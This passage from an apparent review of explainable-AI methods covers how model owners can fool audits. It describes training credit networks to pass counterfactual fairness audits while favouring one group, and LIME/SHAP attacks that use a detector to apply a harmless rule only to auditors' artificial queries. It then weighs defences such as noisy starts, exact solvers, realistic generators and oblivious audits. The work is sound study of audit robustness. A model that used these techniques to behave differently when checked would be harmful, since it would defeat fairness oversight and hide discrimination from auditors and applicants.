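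Kelly and colleagues tested this on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions. The method flipped the classifier's decision on 85% of the brain scans within a fixed limit on visible change, and on 67% of the skin images with a looser limit. Two generative methods could also flip many decisions, but they altered the images far more, and one of them turned its inputs into images that closely resembled each other. As a baseline, Kelly and colleagues pasted the decisive pixels from the diseased image onto the healthy one, which often replaced the whole lesion.

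This approach puts faithfulness ahead of medical plausibility. A small grey patch that makes a classifier detect a tumour looks a lot like an adversarial example, but Kelly and colleagues write that an audit does not require medical plausibility, and that a harmless alteration which produces a diagnosis is the kind of fault they hope to expose. The method is deterministic, so an auditor can repeat it and get the same image. The image still depends on choices outside the classifier, such as the collection of diseased scans and the measure of similarity, and a model owner who controlled that collection could influence what appears. No one has yet asked clinicians whether they find the patches useful.

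The remaining option is to change the classifier. The robust network in Väth and colleagues' test did not need the cone or any other workaround. Its gradients led to images that other networks recognised about 70% of the time, because its training had made it insensitive to faint noise. Counterfactual training pursues the same goal more directly. During training, the developer generates counterfactuals for the model, compares them with real members of the target class and penalises the model for the difference. If this works, plausible explanations are also faithful, because the model has come to rely on features that people can see.

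Retraining a model to make it robust can reduce its accuracy. The robust network classified 58% of ImageNet photographs correctly and ConvNeXt 88%, though ConvNeXt is also a much larger and newer design, so robustness accounts for only part of the gap. Retraining also produces a different model, so it doesn't explain the one already in use. And once developers train a model to produce good-looking counterfactuals, those counterfactuals are no longer independent evidence about it, because the model's owner can choose what the training rewards just to satisfy an auditor, rather than to improve the model.

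## A credit model trained to pass a counterfactual fairness audit

A counterfactual explanation of a refused loan can also show the applicant what to change to get the next one approved. Researchers call these changes recourse, and the effort of making them the cost of recourse. Effort is hard to measure, so in practice they use the distance between the applicant's record and the altered record. Auditors can use this distance to look for discrimination. If refused women have to change far more than refused men to get approved, the lender is treating women worse, even if it refuses both at the same rate.

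*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that a model owner can train a network to pass this audit while still letting one group get approved with much smaller changes to their applications. The manipulation is in the trained network, so it works with an ordinary counterfactual search, and the owner doesn't have to alter the explanation software.

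### Two stages of training

The audit compares how much refused applicants would have to change to be approved. C_P is the average change for the protected group, a historically disadvantaged group such as women, and C_N is the average for everyone else. The model passes if the two averages differ by no more than a set amount. To pass while favouring the non-protected group, the owner trains the network together with a small adjustment δ, which is the same for every record. The aim is that a search starting from an applicant's true record x recommends large changes, while a search starting from x + δ recommends small ones. In one illustration, δ changes a man's age by half a year. The owner can add δ to the records of the applicants it favours, but the auditor doesn't know δ, so it works from the true records and sees equal averages.

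The first stage trains the network's weights θ and the change δ together, to make this sum small:

L(θ) + average of (f(x + δ) − 1)² + average of d(x, x + δ)

L(θ) is the ordinary training error, f is the predicted probability of the good outcome, and d is the distance. Both averages run over the favoured group's members with the bad outcome. The middle term trains the network to approve these people when δ is added to their records, and the last term keeps δ small. In effect, the owner builds into the model an adversarial change, δ, that works for a whole group.

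The second stage fixes δ and adjusts only the weights, to make this sum small:

L(θ) + C_N(δ) + (C_P − C_N)²

Here C_N(δ) is the favoured group's average cost when the search starts from x + δ, still measured from the true record x. The squared term makes the two groups' average costs equal in the audit. Slack and colleagues also require C_N(δ) to be lower than C_P.

For this stage, the owner has to know how a change in the weights would change the advice, but the search that produces the advice may be someone else's software. Slack and colleagues use the fact that a finished search has stopped at a minimum, where the slope is zero. If a small change in one weight raises the slope at that point by 0.2, and the curvature there is 4, the minimum moves by −0.2/4, or −0.05. With many features the calculation uses a matrix of curvatures, but the owner still needs only the formula that the search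 minimises and the counterfactual it returned.

Neither sum includes the protected group's cost after δ is applied, and the published results don't either. The same half-year might help a woman as much as it helps a man. If so, the discrimination lies in who receives δ, and an auditor could not find it by studying the network alone.

### Why a search can miss a nearby answer

Searches like Wachter and colleagues' move downhill and can get stuck in a valley that is not the deepest, and the attack exploits this.

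Suppose an applicant has asked for a 24-month loan, and the model would approve any loan of 12 months or less, but also any loan of 25 to 26 months. The second range makes no business sense, but a large network can learn it. The quantity that the search minimises has one low point at 12 months and another at 25, with a peak between them at 24.3. A search that starts at 24 ends at 12, so the applicant is told that she must halve the length of her loan. A search that starts at 24.5, on the other side of the peak, ends at 25, so she is told to borrow for one month longer, a change one-twelfth as large.

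Both pieces of advice are valid, and both searches worked correctly. During training, the owner tries to put a peak between x and x + δ for as many favoured applicants as possible, while keeping the valleys on the x side about equally far away for both groups.

### What the attack achieved

Slack and colleagues tested the attack on two datasets, German Credit and Communities and Crime. In German Credit, the protected group was women. Communities and Crime covers communities in the United States, and the model predicts whether each one has violent crime. The protected group was communities with a majority of Black residents, and the good outcome was a prediction of low risk. A community can do little to act on advice about its demographics, so this dataset tests the search more than real recourse.

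They trained a separate network against each of four search methods. One was Wachter and colleagues' method and another was a variant that favours changing few features. The prototype method pulls the counterfactual towards a typical approved case. DiCE produces several different counterfactuals, and Slack and colleagues kept the closest of four. These are the average costs on Communities and Crime, where an unmanipulated network was 81.2% accurate:

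| Search method | Protected group | Favoured group | Favoured group after δ | Reduction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 | 20.1 times | 80.9% |
| Sparse Wachter | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 | 2.3 times | 77.9% |
| Prototypes | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 | 2.6 times | 79.2% |
| DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 | 4.5 times | 81.1% |

With Wachter and colleagues' method, the two groups' costs differ by about 1%, the network is almost as accurate as one trained normally, and δ cuts the favoured group's cost by a factor of 20. The absolute changes in δ total 0.80 standard deviations over 99 features, an average of less than 0.01 per feature. The manipulation worked less well against the other three methods, perhaps because their objectives are more complicated. With DiCE, a strict auditor might also have noticed the remaining gap of 7 points between the groups.

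The network trained without manipulation did worse on the audit. With Wachter and colleagues' method, the changes people needed to make for a favorable decision averaged 22.70 for the protected group and 19.11 for the other, and adding δ made little difference. Manipulation hid this gap by increasing the changes required of everyone who did not receive δ, raising the protected group's average by 57%. An auditor who trained a comparison network on the same data might have wondered why the owner's model required changes that were so much larger.

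On German Credit, the paper reports reductions of 1.8 to 2.2 times. The attack could use only 7 numerical features, and with two of the methods δ was large, totalling more than 2 standard deviations. Some of the figures are inconsistent. For the prototype method, the two groups' average costs are 10.51 and 13.98, but the paper gives the disparity as 0.06. The attack seems to work on this dataset, but the exact size of its effect is uncertain. In a further test on about 33,000 records from the Adult income dataset, with DiCE as the search method, δ roughly halved the favoured group's cost.

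Slack and colleagues tested whether manipulated advice looks unrealistic. They measured the distance from each counterfactual to the nearest real case with the good outcome, and divided it by that case's distance to its nearest neighbour with the same outcome. A ratio above 1 marks the counterfactual as an outlier. The paper is inconsistent about whether the advice an auditor would see was slightly more or slightly less realistic than advice from an unmanipulated network. The advice found after adding δ, which required smaller changes, was the most realistic of all, so a filter for unrealistic advice would not have exposed it.

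### Three defences and their price

The most promising defence is to add random noise to the record before the search starts. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 for every feature, far larger than δ, so most searches no longer start on the side of the peak that the owner intended. With Wachter and colleagues' method on Communities and Crime, the reduction fell from 20.1 times to 1.2 times. The recommended changes for the protected group also became much smaller, averaging 11.7 instead of 35.68.

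Accuracy fell to 75.3%, which Slack and colleagues describe as a drawback of this defence. But accuracy and the size of δ both differ between the starting points they tried, so they evidently trained a new manipulated network against each one. The loss of accuracy therefore affects only an owner who tries to cheat despite the noise. An honest network stays exactly as accurate as before, because the noise affects only the search. Even a manipulated network doesn't always lose accuracy. For the sparse and prototype methods, noise removed essentially the whole advantage of δ, and those networks were still about 80% accurate.

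Other starting points gave mixed results. With Wachter and colleagues' method, the reduction was still 16.9 times when starting from the average approved case and 4.3 times from a random start. With the sparse method, a random start made the manipulation more effective, increasing the reduction from 2.3 to 7.4 times. But on German Credit, a random start worked better than added noise for all three methods that Slack and colleagues compared, although they call noise the most effective defence throughout.

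The second defence is to let the search change fewer features. Slack and colleagues removed ten features at a time at random, going from 99 down to 59, and trained a new network after each removal. The attack gradually stopped finding small changes that would reverse a decision, with little effect on accuracy. However, applicants may never hear about useful changes to the features left out. A smaller network also has less capacity to learn the manipulation. In a network with a quarter of the parameters, the attack reduced the changes applicants needed to make by much less, but accuracy fell from 80% to 72%, a loss that an honest owner would also bear.

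These experiments all assume that the owner knows which search the auditor will use, which is often realistic because regulators tend to publish their tests. Slack and colleagues leave open whether a network trained to fool one search would also fool another.

### Searching for the true minimum

The attack works only if the search misses nearby counterfactuals. Slack and colleagues measured the distance to these counterfactuals from the true record x, so a search starting at x could have found them too. If the auditor had used a method that always finds the nearest counterfactual, the favoured group's average distance would have been at most 1.76, not 35.31. The protected group's true minimum might also have been low, in which case the audit would have found easy recourse for everyone.

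Some methods are guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, survey them and cite the attack as one reason to prefer them to gradient search. One of them, MACE, translates the model into logical and arithmetic constraints and uses a solver to check whether any approved input lies within a given distance. If the solver finds one, the program tries a smaller distance. If the solver proves that there is none, the program tries a larger one. It stops when the smallest distance that succeeded and the largest that failed are almost equal. The auditor then has proof that, to within this small gap, no approved input is closer than the one found. Gradient search cannot provide that proof, however many times it is run.

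These methods work well for linear models and many ensembles of decision trees, but they are slow on large neural networks. An auditor with limited time could require a type of model that the solver can handle, much as Slack and colleagues suggest using the smallest network that is accurate enough.

### Advice can jump when its cost cannot

Slack and colleagues also call for counterfactuals that are robust to small changes in the input. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that no method can guarantee this for every model. An attribution gives each feature a number, and their result covers counterfactuals because a recommended change also gives each feature a number. They call an attribution recourse sensitive if it points towards some change that the person can make and that is good enough for her purposes,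 and robust if it is continuous, so that it doesn't jump between neighbouring inputs. For almost any way of measuring what the person wants, there is a continuous model for which no attribution has both properties.

A one-dimensional example shows the idea of the proof. Let the score be x², and suppose a person wants to raise it by 0.5 and can move by at most 1. Moving right by 1 changes the score by 2x + 1, which is enough if x is at least −0.25. By symmetry, moving left by 1 is enough if x is at most 0.25. Someone at −2 therefore needs advice to move left, a negative number, and someone at 2 needs a positive one. If the advice changes continuously with x, it must be zero somewhere in between. That has to happen between −0.25 and 0.25, because outside this range only one direction works. Advice of zero fails a person in this range, because they could reach their goal by moving.

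Recourse is stable for some models. Both properties hold for a linear model, and Fokkema and colleagues prove that they also hold for counterfactuals whenever the set of approved inputs is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two approved inputs stays inside the set. But adding a single squared feature to a linear model can make at least one of them fail.

Their example is a model that refuses every applicant inside a circle of radius 1 and approves everyone else. The counterfactual for an applicant 0.01 to the right of the centre is to move 0.99 to the right, and for one 0.01 to the left it is to move 0.99 to the left, so two almost identical applicants get opposite advice.

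But the changes they need to make are the same size. If the search is exact and the set of approved inputs is fixed, the sizes of the changes two applicants need can't differ by more than the distance between the applicants, because either could first change her details to match the other's and then follow the other's advice. The impossibility result therefore doesn't excuse a model owner when a tiny change to an applicant's details makes the recommended change 20 times smaller. This limit also suggests a better test for auditors. Opposite advice for similar people may be unavoidable, but if the sizes of their recommended changes differ by more than the distance between them, at least one of the searches has missed a smaller change.

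Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should take priority when the two properties conflict. They suggest, among other things, giving people a set of options instead of one. This would also help against the owner in Slack and colleagues' paper, if the search finds both valleys.

### Guarantees about later changes to the model

Recent work on robust recourse mostly addresses a different danger. A lender may replace its model while an applicant is still following the old advice, and the new model may refuse her. *ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026) looks for advice that would work under every model that fits the training data almost as well as the present one. Finding all of these models is usually impossible, so ElliCE approximates them with an ellipsoid around the present weights θ̂:

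½(θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂) ≤ ε

H measures how quickly the training error grows as the weights move in each direction, and ε is the extra error allowed. The lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to an altered record x_c has an exact formula:

θ̂ᵀx_c − √(2ε · x_cᵀH⁻¹x_c)

ElliCE finds the nearest x_c for which this worst score still passes. In the lending example, the advised income of £38,000 and tenure of 2.4 years give a score of exactly zero. If the square-root term is about 0.15 near that point, some equally good model would refuse her. She needs 0.15 more points, so the advice becomes an income of about £38,600 and a tenure of about 2.43 years.

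In tests on neural networks, this made advice much more durable. On FICO home-equity loan data, Turbal and colleagues made small adversarial changes to a network's weights to create others that fitted the data nearly as well. All of ElliCE's advice worked on every one of these networks, while almost none of the advice from a rival method, T:Rex, did. ElliCE's advice also required larger changes, with an average distance of 5.06 compared with 2.77 for T:Rex. They prove that a higher ε always increases the size of the changes required.

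If an applicant's record moves by some distance, ElliCE's advice provably moves by no more than that distance. This guarantee would rule out Slack and colleagues' attack if it held for neural networks, which are what they attacked, but it holds only for linear models, where the set of inputs that pass under every model is convex. In a neural network, ElliCE freezes all the layers except the last and treats the last as a linear model. The guarantee then applies to the network's internal representation of the applicant, not to the features she can change.

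One version of ElliCE gives more protection than the theorem implies. It bases its advice on the nearest real training case that passes the worst-case test. Looking up a case cannot get stuck in a local minimum, so adding a small δ to an applicant's data cannot sharply reduce the change it recommends. But the owner still supplies the training cases and could leave out those that would lead to easier advice.

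*Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) protects advice against any new model whose weights are within a distance α of the old ones, even if the new model predicts badly. The method minimises an objective that combines the effort of following the advice with a penalty for failing under the worst such model. For a linear score, if α limits the sum of the absolute changes to the weights, the worst change alters only the weight of the feature with the largest value. With d features there are only 2d candidates, one increase and one decrease for each weight. The algorithm solves a simple problem for each candidate and keeps the answer with the lowest objective.

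Kyaw and colleagues state that putting the whole change on one weight is optimal for every finite p of at least 1, where p determines how they measure the distance between models. The argument seems to be right only for p = 1, which their experiments use. With ordinary straight-line distance, p = 2, spreading the change over several weights does more harm. For an applicant with feature values 3 and 4, a change of size 1 lowers the score by at most 4 if it all falls on one weight, but by 5 if spread in proportion to the values.

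For p = 1, the algorithm can reduce the price substantially. On German Credit with logistic regression, its average price was 0.85 in one setting, compared with 1.03 for an earlier method, ROAR. The algorithm has not been proven optimal for neural networks, because it first replaces the network with a linear approximation near the applicant. None of the methods Kyaw and colleagues tested on neural networks produced advice that always remained valid under the worst-case change.

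### Do these guarantees bind a dishonest owner?

They hold an owner to honest advice even if the owner later changes the model to avoid honouring it, as long as the new model stays inside the ellipsoid or within the distance α. The applicant cannot check whether it does, so someone with access to both models would have to. A written promise to honour the advice for a year would be simpler and would cover any new model.

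Both guarantees do little against the owner in Slack and colleagues' attack, because they start from the model the owner supplies, and the owner has manipulated that model before giving any advice. With ElliCE, every network in the ellipsoid shares the manipulated layers. Kyaw and colleagues' experiments on networks mostly use LIME for the linear approximation, and a model owner can fool LIME too. More importantly, the guarantees are about validity, and the attack's advice to the protected group was already valid, but it demanded larger changes than necessary. An owner could even use robustness to disguise discrimination, by choosing a higher ε for one group, which would demand larger changes from that group, and justifying the choice as caution.

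*The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse* (Yueksel, 2026) studies advice that consists of a single DeepFool step, such as (0.8, 0.4) in the lending example. A lender can manipulate this kind of advice more simply, by cubing every score. Cubing keeps each score's sign, so no decision changes. But the applicant's score of −2 becomes −8, so she needs 4 times as many points, while the slope at her position becomes 12 times as steep. The step therefore shrinks to a third of its former length, and if she follows the advice, she will be refused again.

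Yueksel found that rescalings of this kind could move the success rate of one-step advice anywhere from 0 to 100% on COMPAS, German Credit and Adult. A lender could use this as an attack, though the paper does not present it as one. Testing points along the same line until the decision changes is an easy remedy, because it gives the same answer under every rescaling.

### Explanations between opponents

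In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) consider such tricks a symptom of a deeper problem. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as a developer debugging a model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may sue. The developer wants the most informative explanation, while the bank has to provide an explanation but wants one that nobody can use against it.

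Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank can usually get an explanation that suits it without training as elaborate as Slack and colleagues', because a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings and, for some methods, the reference data it compares the applicant with. It also controls the exact shape of the decision boundary, which the model's owner exploited in Slack and colleagues' work. When Bordt and colleagues ran four explanation methods on the same person and the same model, the methods disagreed about which features mattered most. A bank could pick whichever it liked and truthfully say that it had used a standard method.

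In everyday life, people have a reason to give honest explanations, because others will stop trusting them if their explanations keep turning out wrong. But a refused applicant may deal with the bank only once. Bordt and colleagues also doubt that testing the explanations would help, because an examiner with limited access can check only that an explanation is consistent with the decision, and one with more access would learn more by testing the decisions directly. They urged lawmakers, who were still negotiating the European Union's AI Act, to say what they wanted explanations to achieve. They conclude that if society is unwilling to give the owner of an opaque model any discretion, it should forbid such models and require ones that people can inspect.

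The argument is strong for scores that rank features, where there may be no fact about which ranking is right. It is weaker for the cost of recourse. Once the parties agree on how to measure distance and which features may change, the model determines the smallest distance to an approved record, and anyone who finds a closer one has refuted the owner's figure. An auditor can keep searching for one with noisy starting points, different search methods and, where the model allows it, an exact solver. This is close to the direct testing Bordt and colleagues recommend, and it works only if the auditor can query the model the lender really uses, instead of relying on explanations the lender supplies.

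## A biased model that behaves well on LIME's and SHAP's test points

An auditor who can query the lender's real model can still be misled if the owner has built it to treat an auditor's queries differently from a customer's application. This is easy to do with LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known explanation methods, because they explain a decision by running the model on artificial variants of the person's record, many of which resemble no real person. Users see only a score for each feature, not the artificial records used to compute it.

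### How the two methods explain one decision

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, starts from the record x of the person whose decision needs explaining. It creates thousands of variants, typically by adding random noise to each feature separately, and runs the model f on every variant z. It then fits a simple linear model g to the answers by making this quantity small:

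Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The weight π(z) shrinks as z moves away from x, so the variants closest to x count most. Ω(g) is a penalty for using many features. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) builds each test point by taking some values from the person's record and the rest from a background record. A feature's score is its Shapley value, a concept from game theory: the average change in the output when that feature switches from the background value to the person's, over all the orders in which the features could switch. Suppose a lender's model approves men and refuses women, the person is a woman, and the background record is a man's. The output falls from 1 to 0 when gender switches, whatever the order, so gender scores −1 and every other feature scores 0. Because n features can switch in n! orders, the usual version, Kernel SHAP, estimates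 the scores with a weighted linear fit like LIME's.

Both methods create test points that describe impossible people. SHAP can give a 24-year-old applicant a background applicant's 30 years in the same job. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, added LIME-style noise to five numerical features of the Adult income data and found that 73% of the variants broke a physical limit, for example by having a negative capital gain. Preserving the correlations between features made no difference. One would expect about 75%, because most people in the data have neither capital gains nor capital losses. Noise around zero is negative half the time, so at least one of the two features becomes negative about three times in four.

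### Two rules and a detector

Slack and several colleagues turned this weakness into an attack in 2020, the year before their work on manipulated counterfactual search. The owner combines three parts: a biased rule b, a harmless rule ψ and a detector d, which outputs 1 for records that look real and 0 for records that look artificial. The combined model is

e(x) = b(x) if d(x) = 1, and ψ(x) if d(x) = 0.

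To train the detector, the owner runs the explainer's sampling procedure on ordinary data, labels the results artificial and the originals real, and fits a standard classifier.

Suppose a lender's biased rule refuses all women and approves all men, while its harmless rule approves anyone whose loan repayments take less than 20% of income. A woman applies whose repayments would take 12%. Her record looks real to the detector, so the biased rule applies and the lender refuses her. An auditor then runs LIME on her case, and say it creates just four variants: a woman and a man with repayments of 12%, and a woman and a man with 28%. LIME's noise has given each variant a negative number of years in the job, so the detector marks all four as artificial and the harmless rule applies. It approves both applicants at 12% and refuses both at 28%. Gender makes no difference to these results, so LIME gives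 it a weight of zero and gives all the weight to repayments.

The detector doesn't have to be perfect. If it randomly misclassifies a share p of the variants as real people, gender gets a weight of p and repayments get 1 − p, so gender comes first in the explanation only if p is more than a half.

In this example, the fitted line predicts approval for someone with repayments of 12%, but the lender refused her. An auditor could look for such mismatches between LIME's linear model and the real decision, but models that were not built to deceive also produce them. When Burger fitted such linear models around points on the decision boundary of an ordinary neural network, the average squared disagreement was 0.109 close to the point and 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood.

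Slack and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets. For COMPAS, the biased rule labelled African American defendants as high risk. For German Credit, it labelled men as good customers and women as bad ones. For Communities and Crime, it used the share of white residents to predict violent crime. The harmless rules used random features that the researchers had added or, for German Credit, loan repayments relative to income. Without the detector, LIME and SHAP both correctly put the sensitive feature first. When two other groups later reran the attack, LIME never put the sensitive feature first on any dataset if the harmless rule used a single feature. SHAP still put it first in 43% of cases on COMPAS, 10% on German Credit and 18% on Communities and Crime.

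In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment and got nearly identical results. They also varied the quality of the detector, measured by its F1 score, where 1 is perfect. As the score rose, the attack on LIME began to work suddenly at about 0.75, while SHAP's explanations got worse gradually from about 0.5. The sudden change for LIME fits the calculation with p, in which the top feature changes all at once.

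### Drawing the variants from a generator

If the variants came from the same distribution as real applicants, the detector could not tell them apart. Several groups have therefore replaced the noise with a generator trained on real records. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, tested three generators. A variational autoencoder compresses a record and reconstructs slightly different versions of it. An RBF network models the data as bell-shaped clusters. A forest of random trees sets some features on the way down a tree and draws the rest from the real values in the leaf it reaches. They used these generators in LIME, SHAP and IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by direct sampling without a linear fit.

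The table shows how often each method ranked the sensitive feature first, for attacks whose harmless rule used one feature. "Standard" means the method's usual variants.

| Method and its variants | Owner's detector trained on | COMPAS | German Credit | Communities and Crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, standard | Standard variants | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LIME, tree generator | Standard variants | 100% | 100% | 0% |
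| LIME, tree generator | Tree generator | 100% | 92% | 0% |
| SHAP, standard | Standard variants | 43% | 10% | 18% |
| SHAP, tree generator | Standard variants | 93% | 28% | 24% |
| SHAP, tree generator | Tree generator | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| IME, standard | Standard variants | 77% | 67% | 8% |

The trees made LIME reliable on the first two datasets but helped SHAP less. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suggest that SHAP still creates odd records because it mixes the generated values with the person's own. They call IME the most robust of the three methods. This is true for the first two datasets, but on the third, IME found the bias in only 8% of cases.

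Communities and Crime was hard for nearly every combination. Many of its 100 features are shares of the same population, such as the percentages of white and Asian residents. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja believe the generators fail to keep these shares consistent and a detector learns to recognize the errors. Saito, Capel and colleagues (2020), in *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling*, had the same trouble with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator is trained against a second network that classifies data as real or generated. With this generator, LIME ranked the sensitive feature first in 99.7% of COMPAS cases and 61% of German Credit cases, but only 2% of Communities and Crime cases.

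Saito and colleagues then used the second network to discard unconvincing variants. On Communities and Crime, the share of white residents still rarely ranked first, but it was among the top ten features in 84% of explanations, compared with 31% without this filter and 9% for standard LIME. An auditor who checks only the top-ranked feature would miss most of this improvement.

### When the owner has the same generator

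An owner may find out which generator the auditor uses and train the detector on its output. Saito and colleagues tested this by giving the owner full access to their generator. Without the filter, LIME's success rate fell from 99.7% to 83% on COMPAS and from 61% to 17% on German Credit. With the filter, the sensitive feature on Communities and Crime still ranked in the top ten 83% of the time.

In Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja's tests, whether the bias was found depended heavily on the generator. On COMPAS and German Credit, LIME with the RBF network found the bias every time if the owner had prepared for standard LIME, but never if the owner had the same network. When the owner had the same generator, LIME found the bias much more often with the trees than with the network, but SHAP with the trees found it only 20% and 0% of the time on the two datasets.

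A detector trained on realistic variants also mistakes some real people for variants and gives them the harmless rule, so the owner can apply the biased rule to fewer people. On COMPAS, the biased rule reached 98% of real defendants when the owner had prepared for standard LIME, but only 54% when the owner had prepared for the tree generator. For SHAP, the figure fell from 80% to 43%. With a perfect generator, the detector would treat real people and variants alike, so the bias could be no more common in real decisions than in the auditor's sample.

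Even then, a bias could stay out of first place. If the biased rule applies to a random 43% of the variants, the sensitive feature gets a weight of 0.43 and a single harmless feature gets 0.57. At 54%, the sensitive feature ranks first. This may be part of the reason why LIME with the trees always put race first and SHAP with the trees seldom did, though two results can't establish that. An auditor should look at the size of the weight as well as the ranking, since a weight of 0.43 on race is concerning even in second place. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja also point out that a few explanations that reveal the bias are enough to raise the alarm, so one in five would be enough, though the 0% on German Credit would not.

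Auditors can also keep their choice of method secret. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys many variants of LIME that sample in different ways, and one variant may expose an owner who prepared for another. On COMPAS, standard LIME still ranked race first in 99.7% of cases when the detector was trained on the autoencoder's output. But secrecy can fail, because a detector trained on the RBF network's output cut that figure to 13%.

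### What a generator does to the explanation

A poor generator can hide a bias without much help from the owner. When LIME used the autoencoder on German Credit, it never ranked gender first, whichever variants the owner had used to train the detector. For one of these detectors, standard LIME had found the bias every time. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja think they had set the autoencoder's parameters badly. Such a failure could happen, for example, if the generator returned only women when given a woman's record. Gender would then never vary in the sample and would get no weight, even if the lender refused every woman.

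Very realistic variants can also make it hard to tell which feature the model uses. Suppose nearly all the women in the data work part-time and nearly all the men work full-time. A generator that matches this data will produce hardly any women with full-time jobs, so it will be hard to distinguish a rule against women from a rule against part-time workers using the linear fit. The unrealistic records that the detector exploits are also the ones that would distinguish the two rules. The same conflict between realism and faithfulness affects counterfactual images.

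Generators also change the explanations of models that aren't built to deceive. For a neural network on COMPAS, switching to the tree generator changed LIME's scores by an average of 0.097 per feature, but SHAP's by only 0.016. It is hard to know which of LIME's two explanations is better. Burger tried several sampling procedures on 250 people from the Adult data and found that LIME's coefficients changed without a comparable change in how well its linear model predicted the real model's output. An auditor therefore can't choose a generator just by checking which one gives the best fit.

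### Looking for the detector

Another defence keeps the standard variants and tests whether the model treats them differently from real records. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) compares the model's decision on each variant with its decisions on the most similar real records. The variant scores b/(a + b), where a is its typical distance to those records that received the same decision and b is its typical distance to those that received the other. An approved variant at distance 3 from approved records and 1 from refused records scores 1/4, which is suspiciously low. If the variants as a group score much worse than real records do, the auditor concludes that the model contains a detector.

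This caught every attack on the three datasets without a false alarm, but for LIME the margin was very small. The gap between real records and variants was 0.11 for an honest COMPAS model and 0.12 for a manipulated model on Communities and Crime, so a slightly different threshold would have flagged the honest model or missed the manipulated one. For SHAP, honest models scored zero or less and manipulated ones at least 0.12.

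Carmichael and Scheirer also discard suspicious variants and draw new ones until the explainer has enough. On COMPAS, this restored LIME's explanations to the accuracy they had without an attack. The method needs real records that the auditor has collected independently, though a tenth of the COMPAS data worked almost as well as all of it. Other researchers have changed how the explainers sample. Neighborhood SHAP uses background records close to the person, and CLIME follows constraints that experts write by hand, so it works only in domains where somebody can write them.

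Recent work supports these defences only against the original attack. Kumar and Kasyap (2026), in *Crushing the Evidence*, found that Carmichael and Scheirer's check still flags models that use a separate detector but misses models with the concealment trained into their weights. They tested this with explanation methods other than LIME and Kernel SHAP. Chauhan and colleagues multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score, and the product withstood better detectors than either method did alone. However, they did not train a detector against the combination, which a determined owner would try first.

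*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of the mathematics behind such scores, still recommends keeping queries close to real data as the fix. This is too optimistic when the model's owner knows the generator or when the attack doesn't rely on recognising queries. *The Unseen Hand* (2026) discusses attacks that shuffle a model's scores among people. Exact Shapley values provably cannot reveal these attacks, although the approximations used in practice sometimes do.

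### Testing with real records

Cryptography can stop an owner from giving the auditor a different model, which is a cruder version of the fraud. *ExpProof* (2025) has the owner commit to one set of weights and prove, without revealing them, that the same model handles every input and that the explanation software ran correctly. But the combined model e is a single model, so an owner could commit to it and prove honestly that LIME had run on it as specified, and the explanation would still hide the bias.

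The attack cannot hide the model's decisions. The owner benefits only if the model applies the biased rule to real people, so an auditor who submits real records and compares the decisions for women and men will see the difference. In less extreme cases, the owner can blame the difference on income or another legitimate feature, which is one reason auditors use explanations.

The owner may also recognise the audit and falsify a few answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate that in an audit of 400 people, split evenly between two groups, two false answers can hide a gap of one percentage point in approval rates. In their protocol, the owner must first answer a much larger set of queries. The auditor then uses encryption to retrieve only some of the answers, without revealing which. Since the owner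 doesn't know which answers count, it has to falsify many more, and an auditor who includes cases with known answers is more likely to catch one. The protocol was designed for comparing approval rates, and it would do little to protect standard LIME or SHAP, because the model in Slack and colleagues' attack only has to detect which records look artificial, not which queries count.

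## Altered pictures of what a neuron detects

LIME and SHAP explain one decision at a time. Other methods try to show what a part of a network does in general. An image network consists of layers of simple units, often called neurons. For a given image, each neuron computes a number, called its activation, from the numbers in the previous layer. Some neurons respond strongly to curves and others to dog heads. Researchers try to find out what a neuron detects by looking at pictures that make it respond as strongly as possible. A model owner can change what these pictures show while hardly changing the network's decisions.

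### Synthetic pictures and real ones

Feature visualisation makes such a picture from scratch. The computer starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the image in the direction that raises the neuron's activation fastest, looking for the image x that maximises

f(x) − λR(x)

Here f(x) is the activation, R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ is its weight. The technique dates from 2009. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that attackers use a similar gradient ascent to find adversarial examples. If the neuron is the network's output for "leopard", counterfactual methods use the same search but add a term that keeps the result close to an original photograph.

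Without restrictions, the search therefore often produces fine-grained patterns like those in adversarial examples, as *Probing the Probes* (2025) notes. The usual remedy is to rotate, rescale and crop the image at random during the search, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. *SALVE* (2025) also penalises large pixel values and abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Many researchers adjust the image's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels. These restrictions make the picture easier to read, but some of what people see then comes from them and not from the network.

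The example-based method is simpler. It runs a collection of real images through the network and shows the ones that activate the neuron most, called top-activating examples.

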